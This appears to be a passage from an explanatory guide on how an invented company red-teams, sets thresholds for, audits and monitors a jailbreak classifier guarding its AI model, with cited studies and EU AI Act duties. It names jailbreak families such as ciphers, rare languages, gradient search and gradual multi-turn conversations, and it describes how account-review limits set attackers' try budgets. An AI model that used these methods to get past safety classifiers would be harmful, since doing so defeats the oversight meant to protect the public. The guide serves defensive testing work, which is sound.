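Staff review any account that reaches five blocked requests and suspend it if the requests resemble attacks. An attacker with twenty accounts therefore gets about 100 blocked tries, so the company allows each automated attack 100 tries per goal in its tests. If the company later let accounts reach ten blocked requests before a review, the same attacker would get about 200 tries and the old test results would no longer apply.

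The company also lists the threats its plan does not cover: employees who misuse their access, stolen copies of the model, and attackers who combine help from several companies' models.

### Attack families, with one held out

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, gives an example of a varied test suite. Its 22 attacks come from seven families, ranging from ciphers and rarely used languages to gradient search. The study runs each attack on 1,120 harmful prompts and also tests the prompts unaltered, for a total of 25,760 tests.

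The invented company uses six families and 200 goals:

- published jailbreak templates
- ciphers and other encodings
- translation into rarely used languages
- gradient search on the company's own copy of the classifier
- rewriting by a language model that learns from each refusal
- conversations that approach the goal gradually

The company chooses which family to hold out at random, because a developer might pick one that he expected the classifier to handle. The random choice is gradual conversations, so the company keeps them out of the training data and doesn't use them to set thresholds.

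The test needs a much larger sample of harmless requests. *AlcaTRAz* uses 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. If a classifier flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.27% by the rule of three, which would mean about 5,400 wrongly flagged requests a day at the invented company. The company therefore measures false positives in a shadow deployment on live traffic. It also tests the classifier on harmless questions that closely resemble attacks, such as those a chemistry student might ask.

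### Budgets for programs and people

Trying each of six families on 200 goals, with up to 100 tries per goal, takes at most 120,000 automated tries. If each try costs two cents including grading, which is an invented price, the total is at most $2,400.

Human testers cost far more. The company hires ten for 40 hours each at $100 an hour, or $40,000 in total. Five are experienced jailbreakers, and the other five are chemists and biologists who can tell whether an answer would really help an attacker. They may use any method within the threat model, including their own programs.

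Suppose none of them finds a universal jailbreak in those 400 hours. If similar people find one at a constant rate, the average time to find one is probably above 133 hours. With an average of 133 hours, the attacker would have about a 26% chance of success in his 40 hours. To claim that this chance is below 5%, the company would need about 2,340 hours of testing without a success, at a cost of $234,000. Otherwise, it would have to make a weaker claim.

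### The release criterion

Before the first attack runs, the company fixes a release criterion and gives a dated copy to someone outside the development team. Otherwise the developers could look at a bad result and decide that the family behind it was unrealistic. The invented criterion has four parts, and the classifier has to meet all of them:

- In each family used for training, attacks succeed on at most 4 of the 200 goals.
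- In the held-out family, attacks succeed on at most 20 of the 200 goals.
- No human tester finds a method that works on more than half of the goals.
- The classifier blocks at most 0.02% of harmless live requests.

The limit of 4 depends on the sample size. If attacks succeed on 4 of 200 goals, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, but with 5 successes it can't. This limit is strict enough that a classifier with a true rate of 2% in all five training families would meet the first condition only about one time in ten. With a true rate of 1%, it would pass about three times in four. The company should know this beforehand, because it may prefer to pay to test more goals rather than risk rejecting a good classifier by chance.

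The limit for the held-out family is looser because we don't expect a classifier to do as well on attacks that weren't in its training data. A limit is still useful, since attackers will invent new families after release.

| Family | Goals on which attacks succeeded (invented) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five used in training | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 | Pass |
| Gradual conversations, held out | 76 of 200 (38%) | 20 | Fail |

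The company would have released the classifier if it had tested only the five familiar families, but it doesn't because of the result on the sixth. The mean over all six families is 8%, which would pass a limit of 10%, so the company judges each family separately. Testers of image classifiers score the worst case over attacks for the same reason.

Someone should read the 76 successful conversations before the company acts on them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of practical harm. If the same share held here, about 6 of the 76 would meet that standard and the classifier would pass. In this example, the company's chemists and biologists confirm all 76.

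Adding gradual conversations to the training data would probably reduce the 38%, but the company could no longer use that family to test how the classifier handles something new. It would have to hold out a different family and train again. If the classifier also does badly on that family, it is probably learning one family at a time, and the company should consider another kind of safeguard, such as a second classifier that reads whole conversations.

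Real detectors differ widely on this kind of test, as two studies using static attacks show. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families try to extract an assistant's hidden instructions, which may make them easier to recognise as a group. Tehabsim and colleagues used a more varied set of twelve families to test detectors that read a model's internal signals. On the open model Llama 3, one of them, MTK, caught 96% of one family and 0.2% of another at the same threshold.

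### Two thresholds and 400 reviews a day

Suppose a retrained version meets the criterion. The company then needs two thresholds, one for blocking a request and a lower one for sending it to a person for review. Users won't wait for that review, so the assistant answers borderline requests and staff read them later the same day. The review can lead to a suspension or a repair, but the user will already have the answer.

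The staff can do 400 reviews a day. The company sets aside 50 for accounts with repeated blocks and 50 for a random sample of blocked requests, to check how many of the blocks were correct. That leaves 300 for borderline requests.

The company aims to set the review threshold so that an average of 260 requests a day reach staff. If requests arrive independently, the daily number will stay below about 292 on all but a few days in a hundred. With an average of 300, the queue would overflow on about half of all days.

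| Score | Harmful requests a day (invented) | Harmless requests a day (invented) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 740 | 260 | The system blocks the request |
| 0.77 to 0.80 | 60 | 200 | The assistant answers and a person reviews |
| Below 0.77 | 200 | about 1,998,540 | The assistant answers |

The system blocks 0.013% of harmless requests, within the limit of 0.02%. It neither blocks nor reviews 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests. This 20% is much higher than the 2% in testing, partly because live requests are vaguer than test goals, and partly because the test counted only attacks that produced useful help. The model itself may refuse many of the 200.

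The company has to set both thresholds on live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model it was protecting, or 2.3 to 5.4 times as many as intended. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts came closer to the intended rate on another, but didn't match it exactly. At the invented company, an error of the same size would send 600 to 1,400 borderline requests a day to staff who can read 300.

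Their thresholds came from only 200 curated prompts, though MTK's false positive rate was still lower when they used equally small samples of real users' prompts. The invented company would find 200 prompts far too few, because at a false positive rate of 0.013% it would expect one false block in about 7,700 harmless requests. It can collect two million requests in a day of shadow deployment.

A classifier needs to be checked at its chosen threshold, even if its overall score is good. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. MTK's average AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.96, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 17% of attacks. The invented company's blocking threshold has to flag far less than 1% of harmless requests.

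### Auditing the requests that nobody flagged

The company doesn't know that it misses 200 harmful requests a day. To estimate the number, a separate team labels 2,000 unflagged requests a day as harmful or harmless. Each check is quicker than one of the 400 reviews, in which staff read an account's history and decide what to do about the account.

If the team checks 1,000 requests at random from roughly 2,000,000, it will find on average

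1,000 × 200 / 2,000,000 = 0.1 misses a day

or one in ten days. At that rate, the company would learn almost nothing about how attackers get through.

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold. Suppose 80% of them, or 160 a day, are among the 20,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Checking a random 1,000 of those requests each day would then find about 8 misses a day. The other 40 misses are scattered among about 1,980,000 requests, where 1,000 random checks a day would find about one miss every 50 days.

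The team makes 1,000 checks in each group. It can't simply add up its finds, because it checks one in 20 of the high-scoring requests but only one in 1,980 of the rest. Each find has to count for the number of requests that its check represents:

estimated misses = 20 × (finds in the high-scoring group) + 1,980 × (finds in the rest)

On a typical day the team finds 8 misses in the first group and none in the second, so the estimate is 160 misses. About one day in 50 it also finds one in the second group, and the estimate jumps to 2,140. The daily estimates average out to the correct 200 in the long run, but they vary too much for any single day's figure to be worth reporting. Averaged over 30 days, the estimate has a standard error of about 52 misses a day. If the team instead spread all 2,000 daily checks at random over the unflagged traffic, the standard error would be about 82, and the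 team would have about 6 misses to study at the end of the month instead of about 240.

Checks in the high-scoring group find the most misses, but checking only that group would overlook harmful requests that the classifier scores low. Suppose a new jailbreak gets 300 more harmful requests through each day, all with scores near zero. The high-scoring checks would still find 8 misses a day. The random checks would find one about every six days instead of every 50, which is slow but would show the change. The company also needs random checks to estimate how many misses could remain unfound. If a month of random checks finds nothing, there could still be up to about 200 misses a day in the low-scoring traffic.

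Labelling mistakes can make this estimate far too high. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless request in a thousand as harmful, the random checks produce about one false miss a day, 50 times the number of real ones. The estimate then rises from 200 to about 2,200. A second person therefore has to confirm every apparent miss, which takes only about ten extra checks a day.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

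*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies for NIST. One complaint was that organisations often have no clear plan for responding when monitoring finds something unusual. The invented company therefore assigns each alarm to one named person, with a deputy, who can take the first step without asking permission.

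| Signal | Normal level (invented) | Alarm (invented) | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test request that every platform should block, sent every ten minutes | Blocked | One gets an answer | Engineer on call | Take the platform offline until the classifier works |
| Blocked requests | 1,000 a day | Below 800 or above 1,200 | Duty analyst | Compare platforms and read 50 of the requests |
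| Borderline requests | 260 a day | Above 300 two days running | Review manager | Find the cause and bring in more reviewers |
| Misses in the high-scoring checks | 8 a day | 17 or more in a day | Audit lead | Group the misses by tactic |
| Misses in the random checks | 1 in 50 days | 3 in 30 days | Audit lead | Search stored traffic for similar requests |
| Universal jailbreak | None | One confirmed report | Incident lead | Suspend the accounts and lower the blocking threshold |

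The company picks these levels by working out how often chance alone would trigger them. With an average of 8 misses a day, 17 or more would occur by chance about once in nine months. Three finds among the random checks would occur by chance in about 2% of 30-day periods. If the new jailbreak added its 300 misses a day, the team would have about an 89% chance of reaching three finds within 30 days. The range for blocked requests is wider than chance requires, to allow for bursts.

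The incident lead can also see in advance that lowering the blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.77 would block 60 more harmful requests a day and 200 more harmless ones. But if the jailbreak scores near zero, the lower threshold wouldn't stop it, and the company would have to rely on suspensions until it had a repair.

Rao and colleagues also report that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring as a system grows. If the invented company's traffic doubled and its staff stayed the same size, the same thresholds would send 520 borderline requests a day to reviewers who can handle 300. So the company has to plan for more reviewers, or stricter selection of requests for review, before it adds users.

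### The rule for updates

Every new version of the classifier has to pass four steps:

1. Rerun every attack that ever got through, along with the original suite. The new version must block all the attacks that the company had already fixed and still meet the release criterion.
2. Attack the new version afresh, with the same budgets and a newly held-out family, and let the attackers adapt to it.
3. Run it in shadow deployment for a day, compare its false positives with the old version's, and label a sample of the requests on which the two disagree.
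4. Release it to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it, and keep the old version ready so that an engineer can restore it within ten minutes.

Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a similar rule in the abstract of a talk listed by SecWest, which runs security conferences. His team uses AI agents to attack its classifier continually and retrains it on the failures they find. A new version goes into use only if it catches at least as large a share of attacks as the previous one and its false positives stay within a set budget. He also warns that the agents produce so many apparent failures that sorting real ones from false ones becomes a separate problem.

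The first step has to cover the whole suite because a fix for one attack family can weaken the classifier against others. MTK classifies a request partly by comparing it with stored harmless and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with attacks from a family that it often missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other families from 47% to 10% and didn't improve detection of the targeted family.

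They also found that MTK's detection of one family on Mistral could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the random draw of stored examples. The company should therefore test the exact version it will release, because a version retrained by the same recipe may behave differently.

A full round of tests may take too long during an attack, so the company allows an emergency update after the first step and a few hours of shadow deployment. The other tests have to follow within a week. Restoring the old version brings back whatever weakness the update fixed, so the engineer who restores it has to tell the incident lead, who can limit the affected accounts in the meantime.

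### What the law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover much of this work, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I. A general assistant would probably fall outside both groups unless its maker sold it for such a use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the law requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the maker has to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The maker also has to take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The law doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a company still has to choose and justify its own release criterion.

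Article 72 requires the maker to monitor the system after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires this monitoring to follow a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans.

The amendment also moved the date Article 15 takes effect to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the previous date for Annex III as 2 August 2026, so makers of those systems have 16 more months to comply. A system already on the market by the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

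The date for Article 72 is less clear, because the amendment postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, says that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I. But it is hard to say which systems the duty can bind before the postponed rules apply.

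A narrower rule may affect an assistant that can make images, even if it isn't high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the maker must correct misuse that it observes or others report. The amendment's introductory text lists content classifiers and abuse detection among the possible measures and says they should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A company would therefore find it hard to defend a classifier for this material that it had tested only against static attacks.

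In the United States, NIST offers less guidance. Rao and colleagues list gaps and open questions in monitoring, including who should do it and how often, and report that practitioners still lack trusted guidelines or standards.
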